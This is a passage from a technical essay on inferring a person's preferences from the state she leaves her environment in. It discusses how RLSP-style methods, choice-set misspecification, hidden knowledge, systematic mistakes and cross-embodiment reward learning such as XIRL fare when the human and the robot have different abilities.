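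| Policy for acting | The inferred policy, or a new one trained in the same simulator | The robot's |

The simulator is used during inference to predict what effects the person's actions would have had, and afterwards to predict what effects the robot's actions will have. One simulator can do both only if the same action has the same effect for both agents. A robot's manufacturer can usually supply a simulator of the robot, but nobody supplies a simulator of the person.

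The random movements are a less obvious problem. Lindner and colleagues started each experiment by running a random policy and recording what happened, which requires no human input. A robot that did this in a house would learn the effects of its own motions but not Alice's, and it would probably break a good deal. The recording also limits the features. If the robot can't reach the top shelf, its random movements never put anything there, so the autoencoder is never trained on a full top shelf. When the robot then observes one that Alice has filled, the features may not capture what is on it. Modeling the two agents' dynamics separately wouldn't fix this, because the reward can only depend on what the features represent.

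The forward policy is both the model of the human and a candidate policy for the robot. The inverse policy learns from the forward policy's transitions, so if it were trained on a robot's body, it would predict which of the robot's actions would have led to a given state. It would then reconstruct a past in which a robot had lived in the room.

Inference produces a policy that explains s_0, and in the skill experiments the researchers evaluated that policy directly. They write in the post that they could do so because "the 'human' and 'robot' were the same", and that this would not be true in a realistic application. They name learning from a state shaped by other agents as an open question. For the running tasks, they separated inference from planning by training a new policy on the inferred reward, but the new policy still controlled the same body.

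Using a different body at that last step would not have been enough to test transfer, because a MuJoCo state describes the figure's joints, and a figure with different joints has different states. A human and a robot can share a reward only over states they have in common. In a room they have many, such as where the cups are and whether the vase is whole. But the full state also includes Alice's body and the robot's, and a reward learned from s_0 may put some weight on Alice's. A two-body test therefore needs an environment with objects that both agents can affect, and features that describe those objects.

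### A version for two bodies

Nothing in the mathematics requires the two agents to be the same. The likelihood of s_0 depends on the person who produced it, so RLSP and Deep RLSP can both use her actions and dynamics throughout the inference. Write π_H for her policy and P_H for her dynamics, with π_R and P_R for the robot's. The probability that she took action a in state s just before the state s′ is then

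p(s, a | s′) ∝ d_H(s) · π_H(a | s) · P_H(s′ | s, a)

where d_H(s) is how often she is in state s at that point. All three factors are hers.

Suppose a jar is on the top shelf. Before considering Alice's behavior, it was equally likely to have been on the counter or at the other end of the shelf one step earlier. If it was on the counter, Alice lifts it up with probability 20%. If it was on the shelf, she slides it along with probability 5%. So there is an 80% chance that the jar came from the counter. If a robot that can't lift anything that high used its own dynamics for the calculation, it would conclude that the jar must have slid.

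A two-body version of Deep RLSP would go as follows:

1. Learn features from states that people bring about as well as from those the robot does.
2. Learn P_H and the human's inverse dynamics from recordings of people.
3. For the current weights, train π_H with the human's actions and dynamics, and fit the inverse policy to it.
4. Simulate backwards from s_0 and then forwards again, all with the human's models, and update the weights. Return to the third step until they settle.
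5. Set π_H aside. Train π_R on the inferred reward with the robot's own actions and dynamics.

Only the last step uses dynamics that depend on the robot's capabilities. If the robot later gets a longer arm, it can repeat that step and keep the inferred reward. This does not establish how reliable the reward is in states that only the new arm can reach.

The second step is the difficult one, because the robot can't learn Alice's dynamics from s_0. Some methods can learn a person's dynamics from recorded behaviour. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate reward and dynamics from the same demonstrations. A demonstrator's choice of actions depends on both her preferences and her dynamics, so they use her choices, as well as the results of her actions, as evidence about the dynamics. On a synthetic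 problem and a transfer task, this made both estimates more accurate and made better use of the data. But the method needs a series of observed actions, because many combinations of reward and dynamics would explain a single final state equally well.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a way to learn a person's internal dynamics, meaning what she believes her actions will do, by fitting them to her behaviour on training tasks with known rewards. The difference between what she believes her actions will do and what they actually do matters in the third and fourth steps of the two-body version. Alice's policy should come from her beliefs, while the state she leaves behind depends on what actually happens. To model both, a robot would need a second set of human dynamics, and it would probably have to learn at least part of that set from other people or other tasks before entering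 her room.

### Work since 2021

The clearest successor to RLSP comes from cognitive science. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers an agent's goal from a single snapshot by tracing possible paths backwards, much as computer graphics programs trace light from the camera back to its source. The method drops two of RLSP's assumptions. It considers pasts of any length instead of a fixed number of steps, and it allows the snapshot to come from the middle of a plan, with each point along the path equally likely.

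That would help with the packed boxes in Alice's living room. In one of their tasks, a fire alarm interrupts someone stacking letter blocks to spell a word, and the algorithm infers the intended word from the unfinished stacks. A robot using the same approach could treat the boxes as part of an unfinished move, if moving house was on its list of possible goals.

The method also takes far less computation than the earlier one Chandra and colleagues compare it with, which simulates whole paths and discards those that miss the observed state. In a grid of 49 squares, the earlier method took over 300,000 samples per goal, while the new one gave comparable results with ten. On the harder block task, the new method had an error of 0.36 with ten samples, against 0.99 for the earlier one, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with a converged estimate and 1 means none. The new method's inferences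 also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 human participants.

Here the observer doesn't need the same body as the agent it observes, only a model of how that agent plans and moves. This is the inference half of a two-body version, but no robot acts on the result. The main tests also use a short list of possible goals, one of which the agent is pursuing, which leaves little room for frame preferences such as keeping the vase whole.

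Research on tidying robots has the opposite gap. One agent arranges the objects and another decides where the next ones go, but no one simulates how the first agent arranged them. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) trains a network to recognise the organising scheme in a partly filled set of containers and place the remaining objects by that scheme. Its scenes came from four rules, such as grouping objects by type or by use, so no person's preferences or physical limits shaped them.

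In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 online users arrange household objects on the shelves of virtual pantries, fridges and cabinets, instead of generating the arrangements with rules. They found the users' arrangements less consistent than rule-based ones. ConSOR, which uses only the current scene, put 37% of new objects where the user had put them, even in types of environment it had trained on. The best method, which also used a large language model and five earlier arrangements by the same user, reached 59%. Some of that gap comes from the language model's general knowledge, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much a single observed state leaves out.

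In these experiments, a placement is just an object paired with a surface, so neither the user nor the robot had to reach a shelf. Reach still affected people's judgments. Online raters tolerated most variations in placement but marked down irrelevant objects on easy-access surfaces, such as the bottom shelf of a cabinet. A robot that can reach every shelf equally well would have to judge easy access by the user's reach.

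Other recent systems separate the preference from the planner, as the last step of the two-body version requires. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) expresses people's spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense preferences as cost functions, which a search algorithm uses to generate arrangements. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) infers a preference from a user's behaviour, then passes it to a planner that has a list of the robot's possible actions. Some of its evaluation runs give the planner the true preference, to separate mistakes in inference from mistakes in planning.

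There seems to be no published experiment in which one agent shapes an environment, an RLSP-type method infers its reward from the final state, and an agent with different capabilities acts on that reward. A small experiment of this kind would not be hard to build. In the apple world from the RLSP tests, Alice could carry one apple at a time and climb the trees, while the robot stayed on the ground and pushed a cart that holds five. The robot would plan once with the true reward, once with a reward inferred from Alice's dynamics, and once with a reward inferred as if she had moved like the robot. The gap between the first two scores would measure how much the robot's score drops when the reward is inferred, and the gap between the last two would measure how much further it drops under the one-body assumption.

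## What the human could not do, did not know how to do, and did not want

The one-body assumption is most likely to mislead a robot about the things Alice left alone. If her roof leaks when the robot arrives, she may have been unable to fix it, may not have known about the leak or how to fix it, or may not have minded it. Only the last is a preference, but the robot would see the same wet patch on the ceiling in every case.

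Suppose that mending the leak costs 1, that a mended roof is worth either 0 or 3 to Alice, and that β is 1. The robot can reach the roof and Alice can't. If the robot credits her with its own reach, it thinks she had two options. Leaving the leak is worth 0 to her. Mending it is worth −1 if she doesn't care and 3 − 1 = 2 if she does. The Boltzmann rule gives

P(leak unmended | she doesn't care) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73

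P(leak unmended | mending is worth 3) = 1 / (1 + e^2) = 0.12

The leak is about six times more likely if she doesn't care, so a robot that started with even odds now puts only 14% on her caring. It expects a mended roof to be worth 0.42 to her, which is less than the cost, so it leaves the leak. But leaving the leak was the only option in her true choice set. If the robot uses that set, the leak has probability 1 whatever she wants, so the odds stay even and the expected worth of a mended roof is 1.5. The robot should then mend the roof, or at least ask.

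Often a person can't do something because it costs too much. If Alice could hire a roofer for 4, she would leave the leak with probability 0.98 if she doesn't care about it and 0.73 if she does. The unrepaired leak is then weak evidence that she doesn't care, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 to 1, and this evidence gets weaker as roofers get more expensive.

The robot also needs to know Alice's choice set when she is more capable than it is. If it can't reach under the sink and assumes that she can't either, it will learn nothing from a slow drain that she could easily have cleared and evidently didn't mind.

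Jeon and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, which treats any human behaviour as a choice. To interpret a choice, the robot needs the choice set, meaning the options the person had, and a grounding function, which translates each option into the trajectories it stands for so that the robot can work out the option's reward. If Alice switches the robot off, her options were to press the button or leave it, and pressing it stands for the robot's path so far followed by staying still. If she says "Don't go into the water", her options were everything she could have said. Staying still would satisfy this instruction literally, but she would have told the robot to stay put if she had wanted that.

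When the evidence is an observed state, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) defines the options as the states the human could have reached in T steps. For Alice, these exclude a house with a mended roof. Jeon and colleagues show that a choice by someone who never errs reduces to a list of inequalities: the chosen option has at least as much reward as each of the others. Each option the robot wrongly includes adds an inequality that may be false.

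### When the robot has the wrong list

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their packaging, and buys them. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she is happy to pay more for less. The robot is wrong about which options she considered, and this error is separate from what the robot itself can do. In the roof example, the robot makes the same mistake because it assumes the human has the same abilities it has.

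To find out which mistakes matter, they simulated a human and a robot in four gridworlds of 400 squares with patches of lava. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but not the weights on lava and time. The simulated human picked the best path in her choice set. The robot inferred the weights twice, once with her true choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by planning with the weights inferred from the wrong set instead of the true one, so a negative regret means the wrong set happened to help.

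| Class | Robot's assumed choice set | Could the human take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some options missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

"Best" here means the option in either set that ranks highest under the human's true reward. The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong set usually didn't change the inferred reward enough to change the plan. The averages for B3 come from a few very bad cases, with a maximum regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3.

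In the bad cases, the human's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose Alice keeps her heavy pans on the pantry floor, and her only alternative was to leave them on the stairs. The robot's list omits the stairs and wrongly includes lifting the pans onto a shelf or hanging them on the wall, which she couldn't do. The floor is the hardest place to reach on that list, so the robot concludes that she likes her pans to be hard to get at, when she actually wants them to be easy to get at.

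Freedman and colleagues explain that B2 is milder because the robot's list includes everything the human could do. As long as she had more than one option, something on the list is worse than what she chose, which limits how wrong the inference can go. The leaking roof belongs to B2, but this limit doesn't apply because Alice had only one option for the roof, and it was the worst on the robot's list. She had many options elsewhere in the house, but they affected only things like the dishes and the laundry, so they can't correct the inferred weight on leaks.

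They also prove that some errors cancel out. The expected regret is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. This explains the mirrored figures for A1 and A2. The result helps little when a robot is taller and stronger than its owner, because its errors will tend to go in the same direction.

The last test used a more realistic bias. The simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. All of these paths crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and the regret was 0.666.

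### Guessing high or guessing low

A robot will rarely know exactly what its owner can do, so it matters whether it overestimates or underestimates the owner's options. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because that makes the mild class A2 more likely and the severe class B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one for robots that assist people with disabilities. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but at best she spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that compares her attempt with every path the arm could take finds that most of them spill less, and concludes that she wants the coffee spilled.

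The proofs assume a user who always picks her best option. That option is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, so leaving some of her options out of the robot's model can never rule out her true reward. At worst, the robot considers only the option she chose, so every reward fits and it learns nothing. Adding options she doesn't have is more dangerous, because one of them may score higher than her choice under her true reward. The robot can then become certain of a wrong reward.

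The two papers also seem to disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot which overestimates the user's options becomes too sure of what it has learned. In the gridworlds, Freedman and colleagues found that assuming too many options tended to make the robot less sure than it should have been. The explanation may be that their robot allows for noisy choices. When choices are noisy, an extra option can weaken the evidence as well as strengthen it. Suppose Alice picks tea, and the robot compares two hypotheses: that she prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, or coffee to tea by 1 unit. If those drinks were her only options, her choice favours the first hypothesis by 2.7 to 1. If the robot thinks there was a second, equally good tea, the ratio falls to 2.0 to 1, because someone who prefers tea could just as well have picked the other one.

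For a robot with greater abilities than its owner, guessing low about what she could do seems safer. The advice to guess high depends on the human usually having had the best option, and a stronger robot will often see better options that she lacked. The robot can also discover an underestimate more easily. If it underestimates Alice's reach, a full top shelf will show the mistake. Freedman and colleagues say that a robot should fall back on some safe policy when it sees a choice it had thought impossible. If the robot overestimates her reach, nothing in the room will prove it wrong, because an empty shelf could always be one she chose not to use.

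Jonnavittula and Losey build the choice set from what the user did. Their robot compares her demonstration with versions of it with small random errors, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands. These versions spill more than hers, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright. Waiting for her to show everything she can do would take too long. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations.

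In a test of the method, ten students used a joystick to steer a robot arm through three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed the students could demonstrate anything, and the students rated its results higher. The study was small, though, and the difficulty came from the joystick rather than a disability.

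The robot could apply the same idea to a room by comparing it with versions in which Alice had done less, leaving the shelves unsorted and the dishes unwashed. It would learn that she cares about shelves and dishes, but it would learn nothing from the roof, which would be broken in those versions too. However, it would also ignore omissions that do reflect her preferences, such as leaving a stack of old newspapers that she could have thrown out at any time.

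### Things nobody arranged

Nobody can affect some features of the world, such as quasars (Rohin Shah's example), so RLSP can't infer what people want done with them. It also can't record that it has no evidence. Its prior is centred on zero, so a feature that Alice could never change gets a weight of zero, just as it would if she had been shown to be indifferent to it. This hardly matters for quasars, but a robot that can reach the roof tiles would have no reason to mend them or to avoid damaging them.

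Shah's dusty vase is different, because Alice can remove the dust. If the robot knows that dust settles by itself and that wiping it off takes a little effort, a dusty vase is mild evidence that Alice doesn't consider a clean one worth the effort.

The atmosphere is a harder case. It suits people because they evolved in it, so a robot that looks only for signs of effort may infer that they don't care what the air is made of. It may even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, because human activity has been adding it. The robot would need features for warmth and mobility to recognize that the carbon dioxide is a by-product of heating and travel. It would also need the right choice set. Almost nobody can noticeably lower the concentration alone, but a robot that models humanity as one agent would treat lowering it as an available option.

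### What Alice didn't know

A person who doesn't know about a problem can behave exactly like one who doesn't care about it. Suppose a damp wall is ruining Alice's books. Moving them would lower her utility by 1, and saving them would raise it by 3. If she knows about the damp, she leaves them where they are with probability 0.12. If she doesn't, moving them seems like wasted effort, and she leaves them with probability 0.73, the same as if she didn't care about books. A robot that is sure she knows will treat the unmoved books as evidence of indifference, with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1. If it thinks there is an even chance that she knows, the ratio drops to 1.7 to 1. The robot therefore needs to estimate what she has noticed, and a robot with better sensors than hers is especially likely to get this wrong if it assumes that she sees what it sees.

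*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with the same problem in people who judge an AI system's behaviour. They may see only part of it. Even if they see all of it, they may be unable to work out the features that matter or to express their own reward as a number. The proposed remedy is to model the features that a person believes are present. The features Alice believes are present include dry books, and her behaviour makes sense as a response to those features.

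People can also leave a preference unstated because they wrongly believe it will be satisfied anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to walk across the river and through the centre. She may well want to see them, but she doesn't say so because she thinks every route goes that way. A guide that knows about the metro could take her there underground.

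Tulli and colleagues represent this with two models that share the same states, actions and goal but differ in their dynamics, one for what the human believes and one for what the robot believes. A state that every successful path must pass through is a bottleneck. The human's unstated subgoals are assumed to be among the bottlenecks in her own model. The robot doesn't know that model exactly, so it does the following:

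1. Collect the bottlenecks from every model the human might have.
2. Work out which combinations of them it can visit on the way to the goal.
3. If it can visit all of them, do so without asking.
4. Otherwise ask the human whether particular states matter to her, choosing questions to keep the expected cost of asking low, until it has a plan that is sure to satisfy her or knows that none exists.

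They report that this works in simulated tasks. The human has to recognise a subgoal when the robot names it, but doesn't have to list her subgoals in advance. The method would help a robot whose abilities allow routes that its owner never considered, but it wouldn't find every hidden preference. If the tourist also disliked being underground, the method would miss it, because she never thought she had to go underground.

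### Telling mistakes from preferences

People sometimes don't do a thing even though they can, know how, and want it done. Suppose Alice has a dripping tap. The effort of fixing it has a utility of -1 for her and the quiet would have a utility of 3, but every evening she puts it off until tomorrow. One evening's delay favours the hypothesis that she doesn't mind the drip by six to one, as with the roof. If the robot treats three evenings as independent choices, the ratio is about 230 to 1. The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, which should even out. As Shah told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, the model can explain a systematic mistake only as a coin that keeps landing on the same side, so a robot using it tends to conclude that the person wanted the bad result.

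The obvious remedy is to infer Alice's mistakes along with her preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's behaviour is the product of a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever turns her reward into a policy, with all its biases.
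2. Observation can reveal her policy at most.
3. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that would turn it into that policy.
4. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't pick out the right pair of planner and reward.
5. So the robot needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't get from observation.

Premise 1 is mostly a definition. Premise 2 assumes that the robot knows what Alice would do in every state, which is more information than s_0 provides, since s_0 is a single result of what she did. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove premise 3. Mindermann and Armstrong add that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

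Premise 4 is the surprising one, and Alice's detours around the vase illustrate it. The sensible explanation is that she values the vase and plans fairly well, but other explanations predict the same behaviour. She might want nothing and take the detour purely out of habit. She might look only one step ahead and enjoy each step of the detour for its own sake. Or she might want the vase broken but always do the opposite of what would achieve that.

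Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to each. They argue that the habit and step-by-step explanations are shorter still, because a program can construct them directly from the policy. The sensible explanation also has to specify Alice's biases, how strong each one is, and when it applies.

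That last claim is a conjecture. They support it by noting that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, which suggests that those judgments contain information that the behaviour doesn't. A critic could reject the conjecture, or object that program length depends on the programming language. But the perverse explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, and simplicity can't rule it out in any language where two minus signs add little to a program's length. Watching Alice in more environments doesn't rule it out either, so in this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguity that remains for a perfectly rational human.

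### What can narrow it down

The argument does not rule out a solution that starts from substantive assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some, because they often agree about what somebody else wants or which of her choices were mistakes. RLSP already makes one such assumption, that Alice takes better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the perverse Alice but is too crude for the dripping tap. Shah told Filan that he had still come to find the Boltzmann model fairly reasonable, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability, though it may infer the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes.

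A second approach is to learn the biases from data. The experiments that Shah described simulated people with known biases in gridworlds. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and assumed the same planner in every task. That assumption alone wasn't enough, as the near-zero scores reported earlier show, so they added one of two others. In one version, they knew the reward for some of the tasks. They trained the planner on those, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards for the rest. In the other, they knew no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained the planner to produce optimal behaviour, then let it depart from optimal as it learned to match the human.

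A household robot could use the first version if Alice sometimes told it what she was trying to do. After watching her attempt several jobs with known goals, it might learn that she puts off anything involving tools, and take that into account when it considers the tap. This works only if she plans the same way in tasks with known and unknown goals, and Shah admitted that he couldn't define "the same" formally. In practice he relied on neural networks to favour simple planners. He also thought starting near optimality was a reasonable way to express the assumption that people mostly do sensible things, although it is hard to control the starting point's influence.

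Mindermann and Armstrong take the environment and the person's available actions as known, so their result isn't about inability. The robot can measure how high Alice reaches or how much she can lift without knowing anything about her values. It can also learn some of what she knows, for example by checking whether the damp is visible from anywhere she goes, or by telling her about it and seeing what she does. These checks rule out many false explanations for the state of her house, but they don't explain why she hasn't fixed the tap, which she can reach, has noticed and knows how to fix. The robot still needs a normative assumption to decide whether her delay is a mistake or a preference.

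### Why a better robot may do no better

Suppose Alice always stacks her wet plates flat in the cupboard, where they go mouldy. She could stand them in the rack, but she doesn't realise that the stacking causes the mould. If the robot's model of her doesn't allow for such mistakes, the robot has to infer that she prefers the plates stacked flat, and that she prefers everything else she could have changed and didn't. It will then conclude that the house is already close to the best she could have made it. If the robot has faster and steadier hands than Alice, it will use them to repeat her mistake more quickly and neatly.

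Some older methods assume that the human's demonstration is the best possible behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes margin methods, which look for a reward that scores the demonstration above every alternative by a fixed amount, even though real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. In Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, the robot learned to copy its users' failed attempts when it assumed they could demonstrate anything.

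This limit has exceptions. A robot that knows what Alice couldn't do can use its extra abilities to get more of what she values, as when it makes 90 staples after seeing her make two. It can also avoid repeating her random slips, because the Boltzmann model doesn't treat those as preferences. But if Alice consistently passed over an option she had, the robot will too, unless it has a model of her mistakes.

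Recent theory suggests that the kind of mistake matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two ways in which a person might learn to act well while a robot watches. In the first, they assume only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward she loses per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. The robot can then predict her best action well by assuming that she will repeat what she last did in the same state. But they prove that, in the worst case, any method's total error in estimating the reward itself keeps growing in proportion to time.

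In the second, Alice makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that approach the truth. If the robot knows β and the overall level of the rewards, it can recover the rewards from how often she takes each action, because she takes a slightly worse action more often than a much worse one. Her mistakes are informative only because the model specifies how they depend on the reward. Without such a model, the robot may learn which action is best for Alice but not how she values the alternatives. That may be enough for a robot that can take the same action, but a robot with a different body must choose among other actions, so it needs to know how much she values them.

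## Copying actions, reproducing outcomes, or sharing a reward

A robot can copy Alice's policy, reproduce the states she brought about, or share her reward. Suppose she keeps her spices on a rack above the cooker. A robot that copies her policy repeats her movements, reaching up and pinching each jar by the lid. A robot that reproduces the outcome gets the jars onto the rack using whatever movements suit it. A robot that shares her reward works out how she benefits from keeping them there, perhaps by being able to grab the cumin while stirring, and puts them wherever she benefits most.

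Copying the policy requires the most similarity between the two bodies. The robot needs a movement that does the same job as each of Alice's, and a robot with a suction cup instead of fingers can't pinch a lid. A robot whose arm has no wrist joint may tip the jar over if it follows the path of her hand.

Reproducing the outcome requires only that the robot can get the jars into the same states as Alice can. It fails when the rack is too high for the robot. The outcome alone doesn't rank the alternatives, so the robot would have to choose by some measure of closeness. If it uses physical distance, the closest place to the rack may be the hot cooker, whereas Alice's reward would rank the worktop beside the cooker higher, even if it is further away.

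Sharing the reward allows the bodies to differ completely, but the robot must sense the features the reward depends on. If Alice throws milk out when it smells sour, a robot that lacks a sense of smell can't evaluate her reward. It might use the date on the carton instead and pour away good milk.

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, discuss how a robot might notice such a gap. While inferring the reward, the robot can also estimate how likely its features are to explain the person's behaviour at all, and a low estimate suggests that a feature is missing. They warn that the existing features sometimes explain the behaviour passably, and the robot then attributes the mismatch to noise in the person's behaviour. Alice's milk is probably such a case, because the date predicts the smell fairly well. Bobu and Peng also describe feature traces, in which a person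 teaches a new feature by guiding the robot from states where it is strong to states where it is weak. A person could teach a cup's distance from a laptop this way, but not the sourness of milk, because every carton from sour to fresh would look the same to this robot.

### The correspondence problem

Any kind of copying needs a rule for what counts as the same thing in another body. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe this problem for animals, robots and software in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. An imitator sees a demonstrator pass through a series of subgoals. It then has to find actions its own body can perform that lead from a corresponding starting point through corresponding subgoals.

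Their formal version uses two relations. Φ pairs states of one agent with states of the other, and Ψ pairs sequences of actions. The pairs form a correspondence if

whenever (x, y) is in Φ and (s, t) is in Ψ, (x·s, y·t) is also in Φ

where x·s is the state that results from carrying out the sequence s in state x. In words, corresponding actions that start in corresponding states must end in corresponding states. The relation pairs sequences because one action of Alice's may take the robot several.

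For example, Alice's "put the jar on the rack" might correspond to the robot's "drive to the counter, close the gripper, raise the arm, drive to the rack, open the gripper". If the gripper opens only 6 centimetres and some jars are wider, this sequence leaves those jars on the counter. The robot must then find another sequence for the wide jars or leave them out of the correspondence Φ, which can be partial. A robot without legs, for instance, might match only a person's arm movements. A correspondence can also be quite abstract. In experiments by the dolphin researcher Louis Herman, dolphins imitating people used their tails where the people used their legs.

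There are usually many possible correspondences between two agents, so Nehaniv and Dautenhahn add a measure of dissimilarity, summed over the steps of the behaviour. If the measure leaves out states, the imitator only has to make matching movements, which they call mimicry. If it leaves out actions, only the states count, and if it also covers just one step, only the final result counts. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, describes their group's later system JABBERWOCKY, which uses data captured from a human demonstrator and several such measures of effects. If Alice slides a cup 20 centimetres to the edge of a tray, a robot with a bigger tray could move its cup 20 centimetres or move it to the edge, depending on the measure.

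The mathematics does not determine which of these Alice would accept. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn leave the choice to an observer, who may be the demonstrator, the imitator or somebody else. For a household robot the relevant observer is Alice, so the robot needs to know some of her preferences to choose the measure, although it was watching her to learn them. If it has her reward, it no longer has to match her actions, but it still needs a correspondence between states, at least for the features in the reward.

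### Features that leave out the body

GAIL, the imitation method that Lindner and colleagues compared with Deep RLSP, fails on video when Alice is the demonstrator and a robot is the learner, because its classifier can always tell them apart by whether a hand is visible.

Third-person imitation tries to solve this by giving the classifier only features that don't reveal whose body is in the video. A second classifier learns to predict from those features whether the video shows Alice or the robot, and the network that produces the features learns to make that prediction fail. The features must still distinguish good performance from bad. If every video of Alice shows a success and every video of the robot shows a failure, features that hide the body can't do this, so the training videos need to include some in which a person does the task badly.

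Such features can support a shared reward more easily than a shared policy. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) explains why. If one network turns Alice's view of a mug and the robot's view of it into identical features, and a second network turns those features into an action, both agents get the same action. In the paper's dataset, people moved naturally and very differently from the robot, so a shared mapping was bound to fail, and the researchers gave each body its own layers for reading and producing actions. A reward can still be shared, because Alice and the robot can agree on how good it is to have the mug on its hook while using different movements to get it there.

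A method can also translate between the bodies without hiding them. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, train a model that maps the learner's observations into the expert's setting and predicts the video there. The learner's reward is the likelihood the model assigns. They report meaningful rewards for recordings of a real robot when all the expert videos came from a simulator. However, this reward seems to favour doing the task the expert's way. If the expert always carried one plate at a time, a robot that carried five might well score worse.

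### Measuring progress across several bodies

In *XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) look for what very different ways of doing a task have in common. An embodiment is an agent's shape and the way it moves and handles things. In their example, a human hand scoops up five pens and drops them into a cup, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. The movements differ, but videos of both begin with an empty cup and end with a full one.

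XIRL learns a measure of progress from such videos without anyone labelling which frames match:

1. Take a frame from one agent's video and turn it into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Find the closest embedding in another agent's video.
3. From there, find the closest embedding in the original video.
4. Compare the frame where this round trip ends with the frame where it began, and adjust the network to bring them together.

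If the trip starts at frame 40 and ends at frame 43, the error is 3 squared, or 9. The method actually uses a weighted average of nearby frames, so that the network can learn from small changes. An embedding that represents how much of the task is done can bring the trip back to its starting frame. One that mostly represented the agent's shape would do badly, because all the frames of the other video would be about equally far away.

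The reward is then

r(s) = −(distance from the embedding of s to the goal)² / κ

The goal is the average embedding of the videos' last frames, and the scale κ is the average distance from the first frames to the goal. If κ is 4 and a video starts at a distance of 4 from the goal, the reward is −4 at the start, −1 halfway to the goal and 0 at the goal.

Zakka and colleagues mainly tested their method on a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a marked zone. They built four agents (a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round agent with two gripping arms) and recorded 1,000 successful demonstrations by each. The long stick could sweep up all the debris at once and needed about 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed about 111. In each of four experiments, the researchers learned a reward from three of the agents and used it to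 train the fourth. The fourth agent learned the task in fewer trials with this reward than with the other learned rewards they tried, such as one from a classifier that recognises finished tasks. They also used a reward learned from videos of real people to train a simulated robot arm to push an object. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that needs people to pair up matching frames. The researchers did not test the method on a real robot.

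These tests are good evidence that a reward can transfer between bodies when both can reach the same goal by different routes. All four agents could clear the debris, so the tests don't cover a robot that can't reach the goal or one that could do better. Under this reward, no result scores higher than the average final frame of the earlier agents. XIRL produces a reward function, but that function conveys an outcome and a measure of closeness to it. The measure can mislead a robot with fewer capabilities. In one of the researchers' examples, an arm that bumps into a drawer without opening it earns partial reward for having moved towards it. This helps an arm that is still learning to open drawers, but an arm that can't grip the handle might earn the most reward by staying pressed against the drawer.

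XIRL can also miss features that never vary in the videos. If no demonstrator ever broke a vase, training did not push the network to represent broken vases, and the reward may ignore them. A shaped environment gives XIRL even less data, because it contains no examples of progress. The robot could still compute a goal from s_0, but it would then be using the crude method that failed in the vase room.

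*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns a reward from how far apart in time two frames are. For each of three tasks, the researchers used 20 videos of people and one demonstration in the simulated environment where the robot would learn. The robot rarely succeeded when the reward came from only the human videos or only the demonstration, but it did much better when the reward came from both. So a small amount of evidence from the robot's own setting may be worth collecting even when there is plenty of human video.

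### Matching states by the distances between them

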